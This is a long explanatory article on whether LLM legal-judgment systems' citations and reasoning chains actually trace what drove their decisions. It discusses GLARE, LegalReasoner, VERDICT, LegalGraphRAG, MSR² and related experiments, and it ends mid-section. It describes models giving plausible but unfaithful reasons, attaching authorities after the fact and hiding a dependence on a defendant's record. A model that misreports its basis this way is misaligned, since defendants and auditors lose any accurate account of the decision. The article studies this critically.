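# Traceability and Interpretability of LLM Legal Decisions Based on Retrieval and Precedent

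## What it means to trace a legal decision made by a language model

Tracing a legal decision means following it back to the facts, statutes and earlier cases that produced it. A human judge's written judgment serves this purpose. Large language models, which are programs trained on large collections of writing to generate text, can now also turn a case file into a decision with a page of reasons. Several research groups have built systems in which the model looks up statutes and past cases before it answers, and they present the lookups and written reasons as a visible legal basis for the result. Whether they are right depends on what "basis" means, and it can mean at least four different things.

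### Predicting judgments with retrieved law

Most of this work concerns legal judgment prediction, the task of predicting a court's decision from the facts of a case. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical definition for Chinese criminal cases, in which the model receives a fact description *f* and must output a triple (*l*, *c*, *t*): the applicable law articles, the charges and the prison term. Researchers then compare the output with the court's actual decision. A match shows that the prediction was right, but not how the model reached it. A model can improve its predictions by using anything that correlates with outcomes in past cases, including factors that courts are not allowed to rely on.

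A model learns a good deal of law in training, but unevenly, and statutes change after training ends. A model may also invent authorities. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited precedents that a chatbot had made up, and *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) lists similar incidents in Britain, Canada and Brazil. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds documents that match a query and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers. The search usually ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query. De Martim objects that this is the wrong test for law, where the correct text is the one in force on the relevant date.

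In the simplest designs the search runs once. Newer systems let the model search as it goes. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to a named component, such as a case search or a statute search. The surrounding program pauses the model, runs the search, inserts the result into the text and lets the model continue. Such a logged request is a module call, and the step-by-step text that the model writes before or with its decision is its reasoning chain, also known as chain of thought. Yang and colleagues write the whole record as

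*f*, *r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *r*ₘ, *a*ₘ, *o*ₘ, *ŷ*

where each *r* is a passage of reasoning, each *a* a search request, each *o* the text that came back, and *ŷ* the final prediction. The requests and results are events that an outside program can log. The reasoning passages are the model's own writing, and the log proves only that the model wrote them.

Even the logged part of the process is biased, because the model chooses the search queries. *LegalEvolver* gives the example of a defendant who borrows a phone and runs off with it. A search for the elements of fraud misses the key issue of what the victim intended in handing over the phone, which separates fraud from theft. Once a model has settled on a candidate charge, its later searches tend to focus on that charge. The list of retrieved authorities may therefore reflect a search for material that fits an early guess.

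### What a past case does in law

Computer scientists working on these systems call any past case that the model sees a precedent, but lawyers often mean something stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that in common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, an earlier decision partly constitutes the law, and lower courts must follow the courts above them. This is the doctrine of *stare decisis*. The binding part of a judgment is its *ratio decidendi*, the proposition of law for which the case is authority. Other remarks, called *obiter dicta*, do not bind. A later court must follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts and making a narrower ruling, one that keeps the factors in the earlier ratio and would still support the earlier result.

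In some other systems, lawyers cite cases, but the court must justify its decision using only other materials, such as legislation. An earlier decision is then at most good evidence of what the law is. Many civil-law countries, whose law rests mainly on codes, are closer to this model, although a long and consistent line of decisions carries weight in most of them.

The distinction between robbery and lesser takings illustrates both methods. In the English text of China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), Article 263 defines robbery as taking property "by violence, coercion or any other method" and sets an ordinary sentence of three to ten years in prison. Article 267 covers forcible seizure, which papers on judgment prediction usually translate as snatching. The ordinary maximum for that offense is three years if the property is worth a relatively large amount.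 A Chinese court has to decide which of the two articles fits the facts.

English law has no separate offence of snatching, so the courts have decided case by case whether it is robbery or theft. In *R v Clouden*, an appeal reproduced on judy.legal, a man broke a woman's grasp on her bag with both hands, and the court upheld his robbery conviction. A later court held that snatching a cigarette from someone's hand without touching the person was only theft, according to LCCSA's summary, *P v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012). The judgment itself, published by the National Archives as *RP & Ors v Director of Public Prosecutions*, starts from a case reported in 1977, in which thieves nudged a sailor off balance and took his wallet.

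### Four questions about a source

A record of searches and reasons can answer some questions about a source and leave others open. Four of them need separate answers.

| Question | What it asks | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Which source entered the model's input, and at which step? | Read the log of searches and results |
| Support | Does the cited source back the statement that cites it? | Read the source against the statement |
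| Dependence | Would the decision change if the source, or what it says, changed? | Run a counterfactual test: change that one part of the input, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes |
| Completeness | Do the stated reasons include every input that materially moved the decision? | Run counterfactual tests on inputs that the reasons leave out |

Computer science also distinguishes support from dependence, but under other names. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe that two research communities use the word "attribution" for unrelated things. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports the output, and contributive attribution finds a source that influenced it. Worledge and colleagues argue that legal work needs both because a lawyer must know that a generated document complies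 with local law and also which documents the model borrowed its concepts from, since small changes in wording matter. They mainly consider the influence of training documents, while *ContextCite* (2024) applies the same distinction to documents in the model's input.

De Martim uses "provenance" to mean the chain of official acts (enactment, amendment, binding interpretation) that gives a legal text its force. In the table, it means only that a given text reached the model at a given step. A log can be completely accurate in this narrower sense and still record the retrieval of a repealed article.

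### One phone, two traces

Consider an invented case under the Chinese articles. A man comes up behind a woman in the street, pulls an expensive phone out of her hand and runs. She feels a tug and her fingers give way; he does not otherwise touch her. The file adds that he served a sentence for robbery some years ago. The system searches its collection and retrieves three past cases:

- In the handbag case, a scooter rider pulled a bag off a woman's shoulder as he passed, and the court convicted him of snatching.
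- In the fingers case, a man bent back a student's fingers to get at a phone. The court called it robbery.
- In the alley case, a man pushed his victim against a wall and emptied the victim's pockets, also robbery.

Suppose the system outputs "snatching" and cites the handbag case for the proposition that a sudden taking without force against the person is forcible seizure. The log shows that the handbag case was in the input, so the trace passes the provenance check. A lawyer reads the case and finds that it does stand for that proposition, so the trace also passes the support check.

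Now a tester edits the handbag case so that the court convicted the rider of robbery, and runs the system again with everything else unchanged. The output is still snatching. It stays the same when the tester removes the handbag case, and when the tester removes all three cases. The decision therefore did not depend on the cited case or on anything else that the case search returned. The model based its answer on the fact description and what it had learned in training, and attached a suitable case afterwards, which is called post-rationalization.

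The tester removed all three cases because, when two retrieved cases support the same answer, deleting only one of them may change nothing. An unchanged answer after a single edit is therefore weak evidence that the retrieved cases together had no effect. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so a careful tester runs each version many times and compares how often each charge comes out.

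Suppose instead that the system outputs robbery. It reasons that the man overcame the woman's grip by force, and it cites the fingers case, which is in the log and does treat force against a hand as force against the person. When the tester changes the outcome of the fingers case to snatching, the output also changes to snatching, so the trace passes on dependence. The tester then restores the case and deletes only the line in the file about the earlier sentence for robbery, and the output again changes to snatching.

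The written reasons never mention the man's record, and neither Article 263 nor Article 267 makes the choice between the two charges depend on one. The citation is accurate and the cited case affected the decision, but a reader of the reasons cannot see that the decision also depended on the record. Omitting an input can do harm even when the input is a proper one. If the deleted sentence had described a knife, the system would have had a lawful ground for its answer, since seizure with weapons falls under the robbery article according to Article 267, but the defence would still have had no chance to contest that ground because the reasons omitted it.

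Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish. Testers can vary only the inputs they think of, and the judgments a model absorbed in training do not appear in any search log. Tests can therefore expose an omission but cannot prove that there are none.

Dependence can also occur without support. *ContextCite* describes a model that writes a false statement because it misreads a passage in its input. The passage caused the statement but does not support it. In the phone case, the model might misread the push in the alley case as a mere pull and conclude that any pull is robbery. A check of support would show that the conclusion is baseless, but locating the mistake would require a test of dependence.

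### Plausible and faithful explanations

Both sets of reasons in the example would sound convincing to a lawyer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The reasons for snatching are plausible but unfaithful. The reasons for robbery are partly faithful, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees and that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found.

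Jacovi and Goldberg give an example from criminal justice. A judge sees a model's prediction that an offender will commit further crimes, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's trust in it has legal consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Lawyers who grade a system's reasons can judge their legal quality and check their support, but the grades are not evidence of whether the decision depended on those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the description of a system as interpretable by design as a claim to verify, and the same applies to a reasoning chain with module calls.

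There is some reason to expect language models' explanations to be more plausible than faithful. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings of their answers, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that this objective may conflict with faithful self-explanation, though this cause is still a hypothesis. It is better established that faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can disagree.

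Citations are a special case of explanation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) defines a citation that links a statement *s* to a document *a* as faithful if *a* is among the retrieved documents (provenance), *a* supports *s* (support), and *a* had a causal effect on *s* (dependence). The definition does not require completeness, so every citation in an answer can be faithful even if an unmentioned input also affected the result.

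Their example is a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then searched for a document that agreed. The citation is correct and the output is identical either way, so a reader cannot tell from the text which happened, and the same is true of the handbag case.

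Many papers on retrieval use "faithfulness" for what the table calls support, so a published faithfulness score may measure support instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related confusion between faithfulness to the user's input and faithfulness to the model's own decision process. A high score of one kind does not imply a high score of the other.

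Sound legal reasons can make a single decision defensible however the model reached it, but they are a weaker ground for relying on the system in the next case. If the handbag case is good law and fits the facts, snatching is a defensible charge. A lawyer might therefore argue that how the model reached the answer matters little, since human judges may also reach a result first and find the authorities later, and a court of appeal reviews the reasons in the judgment, not the judge's private thinking. De Martim leans this way, arguing that an account of why a model produced an answer is insufficient without the official acts that give the answer legal force. But if a higher court overruled the handbag case tomorrow, a reader of the reasons would expect the system's answers to change, and the results above indicate that they would not.

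### Who needs which answer

Many legal systems require courts to give reasons, and de Martim links a decision's legitimacy to whether the reasoning and authority behind it can be reconstructed. Different users want different things from those reasons.

A defendant deciding whether to appeal needs to know which parts of the decision to challenge. Support shows whether the cited case contains what the decision attributes to it. Dependence shows whether a successful challenge on that point would have changed the result, and in the first trace it would not have. The man in the second trace also needs completeness, because his best objection concerns a sentence missing from the stated reasons.

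Appeal courts can redo the legal analysis themselves, so they mostly need provenance and support. They need to know that the cited authority exists, that the system had the right text, and that the text supports the claim it is cited for. They also need completeness when an appellant complains that something improper influenced the outcome.

Auditors look at many decisions at once, typically to find out whether a system treats like cases alike or reacts to a defendant's record or birthplace. They need dependence and completeness, and for both they must be able to rerun the system on altered files.

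## The case for traceability: module calls and precedent reasoning paths

Designers of legal prediction systems usually support their claims of traceability with accuracy scores and a worked example, and seldom rerun a case on an altered file. GLARE, a system for Chinese criminal cases from Renmin University of China, is useful for examining this kind of evidence because its designers claim traceability in strong terms and publish results with each part of the system removed.

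In *GLARE*, Yang, Deng and Dou (2025) address a weakness in language models that reason at length before answering. Given a criminal case, these models tend to settle on the most likely charge without comparing it with similar ones, and their reasoning stays short and superficial. They attribute this more to a lack of specialised legal knowledge than to a lack of reasoning ability, so GLARE lets the model call three modules as it works. GLARE predicts the charge and the law article, but not the prison term.

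### How GLARE builds its trace

The model reads the facts and makes its first module call by writing its candidate charges between two special markers. The program then widens the list. Chinese criminal law groups offences into chapters, so for each candidate charge *c* the program looks up the *k* most similar charges in the same chapter and the *k* most similar in other chapters. It also looks up the *k* charges that most often appear together with *c* in past cases. The expansion set is the union of the three lists:

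*E*(*c*) = same-chapter(*c*) ∪ other-chapter(*c*) ∪ co-occurring(*c*)

With *k* set to three, one candidate can bring in up to nine others. If the model's first candidate in the phone case is snatching, the program will probably also return robbery and theft, since the same chapter covers all three. This partly fixes the problem of an early guess narrowing every later search. The model now has to consider neighbouring charges, although its own guess still determines which ones.

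The same request returns five past cases, which a retrieval model chooses by comparing the facts of the new case with those of about 100,000 cases in the training data. Ordinary precedent retrieval would supply the facts and outcome of each past case. GLARE adds a reasoning path, which a language model writes in advance to explain why the recorded charge fits and why similar charges do not. One path concerns a defendant named Song, who bought two forged tax invoices to document rent payments. It concludes that Song committed the offence of issuing false invoices. It rules out possession of forged invoices, because possession was only the means to a more serious offence, and illegal sale of invoices, because Song was the buyer.

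The model then works through the candidate charges and can ask for a web search when it lacks a rule. The instructions steer it towards narrow questions. It might first ask how negligent homicide differs from the offence of causing a serious accident at work, and then ask what counts as "production operations" under the second offence. The model reasons from the results in the form of a syllogism: the retrieved rule is the major premise, the facts of the case are the minor premise, and the conclusion follows from the two. In symbols,

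*R*ₜ = *M*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *f*)

where *M* is the language model, *R*ₜ the current step of reasoning, *q*ₜ the search query, *d*ₜ the documents that came back and *f* the facts. The formula lists the inputs to a step. How much each input affects the step is a separate matter.

GLARE does well on provenance because it records every module call. A reader can see which charges the model considered, which past cases it received and what it searched for. The web search is the weakest part of the record. Yang, Deng and Dou write that they draw only on official sources, but the search settings they report only filter results by country and keep the first ten. Web pages also change, so an auditor would need the retrieved text as well as the query. Another gap appears at the end of the process. If the model names a charge that is not on the benchmark's fixed list, the program substitutes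 the most similar charge that is, so the reasoning chain can support one charge while the system outputs another.

GLARE's designers claim that its module calls do more than record sources. They write that the calls ensure "each reasoning step has a clear knowledge basis", and they criticise ordinary RAG for often leaving retrieved cases without an explicit link to the decision. They argue that a model that sees only past facts and outcomes matches cases by similarity and copies the result. Their argument has some force, because the result of a module call enters the text before the model writes its next step and can therefore influence it, while a citation added to a finished answer cannot influence that answer. But the result may still have no effect on the next step, and the direct evidence offered for GLARE's interpretability is a comparison of three methods on a single case.

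### Accuracy with and without the modules

The main experiment uses QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, on 1,000 cases from CAIL2018, a large public collection of Chinese criminal cases. Yang, Deng and Dou sampled the cases evenly across charges. They report accuracy and macro-F1. The F1 score for a charge combines how many of the system's predictions of that charge are right with how many of the actual cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight for every charge, so an obscure offence counts as much as theft.

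| Charge prediction with QwQ-32B on CAIL2018 | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Five precedents, facts and outcomes only | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| GLARE | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| GLARE without charge expansion | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| GLARE without web search | 89.6 | 87.9 |
| GLARE without precedents and their paths | 80.0 | 78.1 |
| Difficult charges, no retrieval | 78.4 | 57.0 |
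| Difficult charges, five precedents | 84.6 | 65.5 |
| Difficult charges, GLARE | 90.7 | 75.7 |

The original results label the second column of the three removal experiments as macro-precision, but the full system's figure in that column is its macro-F1.

Plain precedent retrieval accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. GLARE adds 0.3 points, or three cases in 1,000, and a second run could easily change the score by that much. The gap in macro-F1 is larger, at 1.5 points, and 3.1 points for law articles. GLARE therefore seems to improve on plain retrieval mostly for uncommon charges.

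The results on difficult charges support the same conclusion. These are charges with fewer than 100 cases and charges that models often confuse, such as robbery and snatching. GLARE beats plain retrieval here by 6.1 points in accuracy and 10.2 in macro-F1, which is the best evidence that its additional components are useful. Yang, Deng and Dou explain that plain retrieval struggles to find relevant precedents for such charges. Their experiments do not show which part of GLARE makes up for this, since they removed modules only on the full test set. The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. If the difficult cases belong to the same 1,000 and make up more than about 5% of them, GLARE must do slightly worse than plain retrieval on the rest.

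### What removing a module can show

An experiment that removes one component and measures the effect on performance is called an ablation. It answers an engineer's question, whether the component is worth having. To see what it implies for a single decision, let *g* be the number of cases that the system gets right with the module and wrong without it, and let *h* be the number for which the reverse holds. Over *N* cases, the reported change in accuracy is

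(*g* − *h*) / *N*

Removing charge expansion lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, so *g* − *h* = 1. The module may have changed only one decision in the test set, or it may have corrected 51 and spoiled 50. The published figure is the same in both situations, although an auditor would regard them very differently. The figure also leaves out cases in which the module replaced one wrong charge with another.

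Removing the precedent module reduces the number of correct decisions by 97, so at least 97 decisions changed from right to wrong. This is substantial evidence that the model depends on the precedents, because random variation between runs is unlikely to explain so many changes. However, the ablation removed five past cases, their recorded charges and their reasoning paths together, so the result does not show which case mattered or whether the model used the facts, the charge or the path. A further experiment could keep the facts and charges and remove only the paths. The closest available comparison is plain retrieval, which supplies facts and charges without paths and scores 89.4%.

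The same figures also imply that GLARE can often reach the correct charge without precedents. GLARE was right in 897 cases with precedents and 800 without them, so at least 697 cases were right both ways. In each of those, the trace displays five precedents as part of the basis for the charge, yet the system reaches the same charge without them. The model with no modules was right in 825 cases, so by the same arithmetic it shares at least 722 correct answers with GLARE, about four-fifths of GLARE's total. This overlap does not prove that the precedents had no influence, because a misleading one might still have changed the answer. But a defendant who reads one of GLARE's traces cannot tell whether the system would have reached the same charge without the precedents.

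GLARE without its precedents scores 80.0%, below the bare model's 82.5%. Charge expansion and web search appear to have made the decisions worse when used without precedents. A longer list of candidates may give the model more chances to choose wrongly when it has no examples to help it decide. Search-o1, a general-purpose system that searches the web when it is uncertain, also scores slightly below the bare model, at 81.8%. Module calls can therefore make a trace longer and better documented while the decision becomes less reliable.

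### Reasons written to fit a known result

A language model writes GLARE's reasoning paths, though they look like the courts' reasons for past judgments. The prompt gives the model the facts of the case, the correct charge and a list of other charges, and asks it to justify the correct charge and rule out the others. The paths are therefore post-rationalizations by design. They cannot draw on the court's own reasoning, because CAIL2018 supplies only facts, law articles, charges and prison terms. A path may still be good law, and Song's path reads like a competent student answer, but its quality does not show that the court reasoned in the same way.

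The difference matters when a system relies on the path as if it were the precedent. Suppose the court in the handbag case convicted the scooter rider of snatching because the prosecution had never alleged robbery. A model given only the facts and the charge might write that pulling at a bag is not force against the person. GLARE could then apply that distinction to the phone case and attribute it to the handbag case, even though it is not part of that case's *ratio*. The trace would show the correct provenance, but the precedent would not support the reasoning, and a lawyer would discover this only by reading the original judgment. A useful test would be to give the path-writing model a wrong charge and see whether it produces an equally confident path.

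The path also names the correct charge, which in Song's case appears at the very top. The GLARE paper criticises plain retrieval because it lets models copy outcomes, but GLARE's own precedents allow the same copying, and experiments that alter recorded outcomes have found that models do copy them.

LegalReasoner ties its reasons to the known result in a different way. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, trained a second model, called a process verifier, to check each step of reasoning as the first model writes it. Their main dataset consists of 58,130 Hong Kong cases, in which the system must predict whether the court supported or rejected the plaintiff's claim. The training labels for the verifier score each step from three angles. Correctness concerns the step's fit with the facts and the law, and progressiveness concerns whether it moves towards a judgment. GPT-4 assigned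 both scores by comparing the step with the court's reasoning and decision. The third score, potential, comes from sampling *N* ways of continuing from the steps so far:

Potential = (number of continuations that end in the court's actual decision) / *N*

The lowest of the three scores becomes the step's score, and the system tries to repair any step that falls below 0.5. In one illustration, a step gets 0.8 for correctness and 0.7 for progressiveness, but the system rejects it because only a third of the continuations reach the court's decision. The verifier is not given the outcome of a new case, but it was trained on labels that favour steps leading to the court's known decision. It can therefore mark a sound point in favour of the losing side as a mistake.

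The verifier does add useful information to the record. In a worked example, a passenger sues a railway company after slipping in a station. The first analysis wrongly applies strict liability, which would make the company liable even without fault. The system flags the error, retrieves the ordinance on occupiers' liability and several precedents, and rewrites the analysis around reasonable care. A reader who can see the rejected step learns what the legal research changed, which would not be visible in the final text alone. On 160 steps that Shi and colleagues labelled by hand, the verifier correctly judged whether a step was sound 85.7% of the time.

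Another reason to treat LegalReasoner's accuracy figures with some caution is that GPT-4 supplemented the fact descriptions using the courts' reasoning and judgments, so that the descriptions would contain enough information to reach the courts' results. GPT-4 and legal reviewers then checked that the descriptions did not give away the outcome, but facts selected with the outcome in view still make an easier test than the file a court receives before trial.

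*VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) organises its trace around drafts and objections. It assigns language models the roles of a panel of judges and its staff. One extracts the important facts, another retrieves statutes, and a third drafts an opinion. A supervisor compares the draft with the statutes, past cases and a stock of short rules called micro-directives, then passes it or rejects it with comments. A rejected draft goes back for revision, but after a maximum number of rounds it moves on even if it has not passed. A model acting as presiding judge then writes the final decision.

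In the published example, a man hit a stranger with a beer bottle at a barbecue stall because the stranger had looked at him. The charge in the first draft was intentional injury. The supervisor rejected it, citing the public place and the lack of any personal motive, and the system ended with the correct charge, "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Of all the traces discussed here, this one comes nearest to showing dependence within a single case, because the charge changed right after the supervisor's comment. But that comment included the article to apply. Only a rerun without the retrieved micro-directive could show whether the supervisor's objection came from the directive or from the model's training.

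The micro-directive that venting anger in a public place falls under Article 293 also raises a legal difficulty. The system wrote it by summarising earlier cases, and no court or legislature adopted it, so it has none of the official history that de Martim requires of a legal source. VERDICT adds a reasoning trace to its memory only when the final verdict matches the true one. This filter keeps out wrong verdicts but lets in bad reasoning that happened to reach the right verdict, and later directives may build on that reasoning.

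### Shortlists, checklists and sentencing factors

Other systems record the parts of a decision more than its drafting history. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, PLJP. A small classifier trained on past judgments first proposes a few candidate labels, and a retrieval program finds the most similar past case for each. A large language model then compares three precedents with the new case and picks a label. It chooses the law article first, then the charge with the article added to its input, and then the prison term using both.

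Giving each candidate exactly one precedent avoids a problem with GLARE's method, in which all five retrieved cases may carry the same charge and outweigh the alternatives. However, the program selects each precedent because of its label. Wu and colleagues describe the precedent as a supplementary explanation of the label, so it is more an illustration than an authority. The shortlist comes from a classifier that outputs no reasons, and if the right charge is missing from the list, the language model has no precedent for it.

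The classifier has a large influence on the results. On cases from 2022 onwards, PLJP predicted the law article correctly 94.2% of the time with one classifier and 87.7% with a weaker one. In either version, the trace would show three labels and three cases, but not why those labels were selected. Language models needed this help in 2023. On its own, GPT-3.5 Turbo got fewer than half of the CAIL2018 charges right. QwQ-32B gets 82.5% right unaided, although on a different selection of cases. As models learn more law in training, retrieved material is more likely to repeat what they would have answered anyway, so a list of sources becomes weaker evidence that the answer depended on them.

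*LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove unsuitable sources before the decision. It stores cases, law articles and official interpretations in a linked structure and divides the work among three roles. A Researcher gathers candidate cases and articles. An Auditor checks each article against a list of yes-or-no questions. For fraud, the questions are whether the defendant fabricated facts or concealed the truth, whether the victim was misled as a result, and whether the victim handed over property because of the mistake. The Auditor deletes articles that fail, along with the cases and charges attached to them. An Adjudicator then decides based on what is left and cites it.

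These checklists are useful to a lawyer because each answer is a specific claim about the facts that the defence can dispute. The deletions also matter, because if the Auditor wrongly discards an article, the Adjudicator never receives the cases linked to it, and a reader who sees only the final citations will not know those cases existed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues claim that their system guarantees traceability, which they measure by counting "traceable correct" predictions. A prediction qualifies if the charge is right and the system retrieved the correct articles. The measure is useful for exposing right answers that have no legal source behind them, but it does not test whether the prediction depended on the retrieved articles. In the first trace of the phone case, suppose that snatching was the correct charge and that the system had also retrieved Article 267. The prediction would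 count as traceable even if the retrieved material had no effect on the model's answer.

Prison terms pose a harder problem, since the statute usually gives only a range. The system MSR² searches statutes, legal books, sentencing guidelines and more than ten million past judgments, and the model labels each query with the type of source it wants. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and a score tells it which were better. Before deciding, the model must list the factors relevant to the sentence, such as the amount stolen or a confession. The training score is

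*R* = 0.8 × *O* + 0.2 × *P*

where *O* is 1 if the predicted sentence falls in the right range and 0 otherwise, and *P* is a second language model's rating of the factors. The rating agrees moderately well with legal experts, with a correlation of 0.59 on 200 cases, against 0.64 among the experts themselves.

That second model receives the facts and the list of factors, but not the prison term. The process reward therefore encourages the model being trained to list factors that the facts support, but that model could earn the full reward and still choose the prison term on other grounds.

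In the fraud case that Chen, Li and colleagues use as their example, the defendant took 50,000 yuan. MSR² retrieves the fraud statute, detects that it does not define a "huge" amount, and finds in the Hunan guidelines that 50,000 yuan qualifies, which puts the starting range at three to ten years. It then finds that compensation and forgiveness can reduce the term by up to 40%, and outputs a sentence of three years, the same as the court's. Anyone can check the threshold against the guidelines, but the published reasoning does not include a starting term or a percentage reduction. A five-year term less 40% gives three years, but so do many other combinations, so the defendant cannot tell how much the forgiveness reduced the sentence.

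### Ablations in the other systems, and a test that changes the input

The papers on these later systems also report ablations. The scores below come from different tasks and selections of cases, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. LegalGraphRAG's score is low partly because of a small model and a test set weighted towards rare and multiple charges.

| System | What the accuracy refers to | Component removed | Full system (%) | Without it (%) |
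|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalReasoner | Claim supported or rejected, Hong Kong cases | Verification and correction | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| MSR², after 140 training steps | Range of the prison term | Process reward | 38.4 | 36.2 |
| MSR², after 140 training steps | Range of the prison term | All sources except statutes | 38.4 | 35.1 |
| LegalGraphRAG | Charge | Auditor | 40.9 | 37.5 |
| VERDICT | Charge, cases from 2025 | Memory of cases and directives | 85.8 | 81.3 |

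Each component improves accuracy on average, but as with GLARE, the figures don't show which decisions changed or what changed them. The process reward in MSR² acts only during training, so its ablation shows that the reward produced a better model, not that the listed factors determine the sentence. Shi and colleagues also removed LegalReasoner's step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy fell by 10.8 points. Writing out the steps evidently helps, but only tests that edit the steps can establish whether the decision follows from their content.

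No experiment on GLARE, LegalReasoner, MSR², LegalGraphRAG or VERDICT changes one cited source in one case and reruns the decision with everything else unchanged. The main results for PLJP are even further from such a test because they compare the accuracy of whole systems.

The closest thing to it is a preliminary study for LegalGraphRAG, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary RAG system the correct law articles for each case and then added similar ones that did not apply. With the correct articles alone, the system predicted 42.8% of charges correctly. Adding two irrelevant articles reduced this to 34.9%, and adding six reduced it to 29.8%. The average error in the prison term rose from 24.3 to 31.7 months. Only the extra articles varied, so the fall in accuracy is good evidence that retrieved text affects decisions.

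It is also evidence of dependence without support, because the articles that led the system into error had no legal bearing on the case. A reader checking only whether the correct article was in the input would have found it there every time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built the Auditor to filter out such articles, but they ran this test on ordinary RAG, not on LegalGraphRAG. The ablation suggests that the Auditor helps, but it is still unknown how often an inapplicable article gets past it and changes the charge.

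## Checks of the written output: court opinions, rubrics and citation audits

Rerunning a case on altered sources requires access to the system and a lot of computation. Most evaluators instead compare the finished text with a real court's judgment, a list of the issues the court decided, or the sources the text cites. These comparisons catch many errors that an accuracy score would miss.

### Comparison with a real court's judgment

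Legal realists suspect that judges often decide on political or personal grounds and write the doctrinal reasons afterwards, a form of post-rationalization. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked whether legal doctrine constrains the decisions of language models, and in what form it constrains them most.

The experiment used 13 cases on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of assembly. A model read a short summary of the facts from the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, predicted whether the country had violated the article, and wrote reasons. Seven model configurations (six models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort) were tested under six conditions. Retrieval drew on the Court's own guide to Article 11. Vector retrieval finds passages close in meaning to the facts, and graph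 retrieval follows links in a map of the doctrine, from each stage of the analysis to its legal tests, questions and leading cases.

| What the model received besides the facts | Correct outcomes (%) | Score for the answer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 | 0.64 |
| An outline of the doctrine | 74.9 | 0.64 |
| Vector retrieval | 80.2 | 0.68 |
| Graph retrieval | 87.2 | 0.71 |
| Both, side by side | 90.1 | 0.71 |
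| Both, merged by GPT-5 into a plan of questions and precedents | 95.6 | 0.78 |

The figures are averages over the seven configurations. Other language models determined 85% of the answer score by grading the reasons on eight criteria, including legal accuracy, use of precedent and openness about sources.

All four forms of retrieval improved outcomes by a statistically significant margin, and the improvement came from the additional legal material. Engel and colleagues conclude that legislators could control models by requiring them to justify decisions in doctrinal terms, but the bare outline, which is the condition closest to such a requirement, had no detectable effect on outcomes or reasons.

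The experiment produced 4,914 observations, but they come from only 13 cases, so each case accounts for 7.7 percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 76.9% to 100% with vector retrieval, a gain of three correct cases. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort fell from 11 correct cases to 7, so the same kind of material that helped most models seems to have led this one to wrong answers.

Some models may also have seen the judgments in training. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have training data that ends before the Court decided the 13 cases, and both improved with retrieval. Even these two could have received information about the judgments through the plans or the guide. GPT-5, whose training data ends later, wrote the plans used in the last condition, although they were supposed to contain no legal conclusions. The guide dates from 2025 and might discuss some of the test cases.

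Engel and colleagues also report a composite score that includes retrieval quality, on which the merged condition gains 0.225. This overstates how much the reasons improved. According to their formula, the composite should equal the answer score when there is no retrieval, but the published values are three-quarters of the answer score, as if the missing retrieval had scored zero. The gain on the answer score alone is 0.14.

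Their most useful result for traceability is that the link between good reasons and correct outcomes disappeared with vector retrieval, whether used alone or alongside graph retrieval. Answers with higher composite scores were more often right when no retrieval was used, but with vector retrieval the estimates lean slightly the other way. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieved material makes up for weak reasoning. Whatever the cause, a judge who receives a well-argued draft from such a system cannot treat the quality of the argument as a sign that the outcome is correct.

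Retrieval raised the grades for precedent and openness about sources the most. This is unsurprising because a model can repeat the citations it receives, and the graders see the citations but not their effect on the decision. The experiment also includes a metric called faithfulness, but it measures support, meaning whether the reasons stick to the retrieved text.

### Grading the reasons issue by issue

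A single overall grade leaves the grader to decide what a good opinion should contain. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the court's judgment to build a checklist for each case. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts, 300 of which form the test set.

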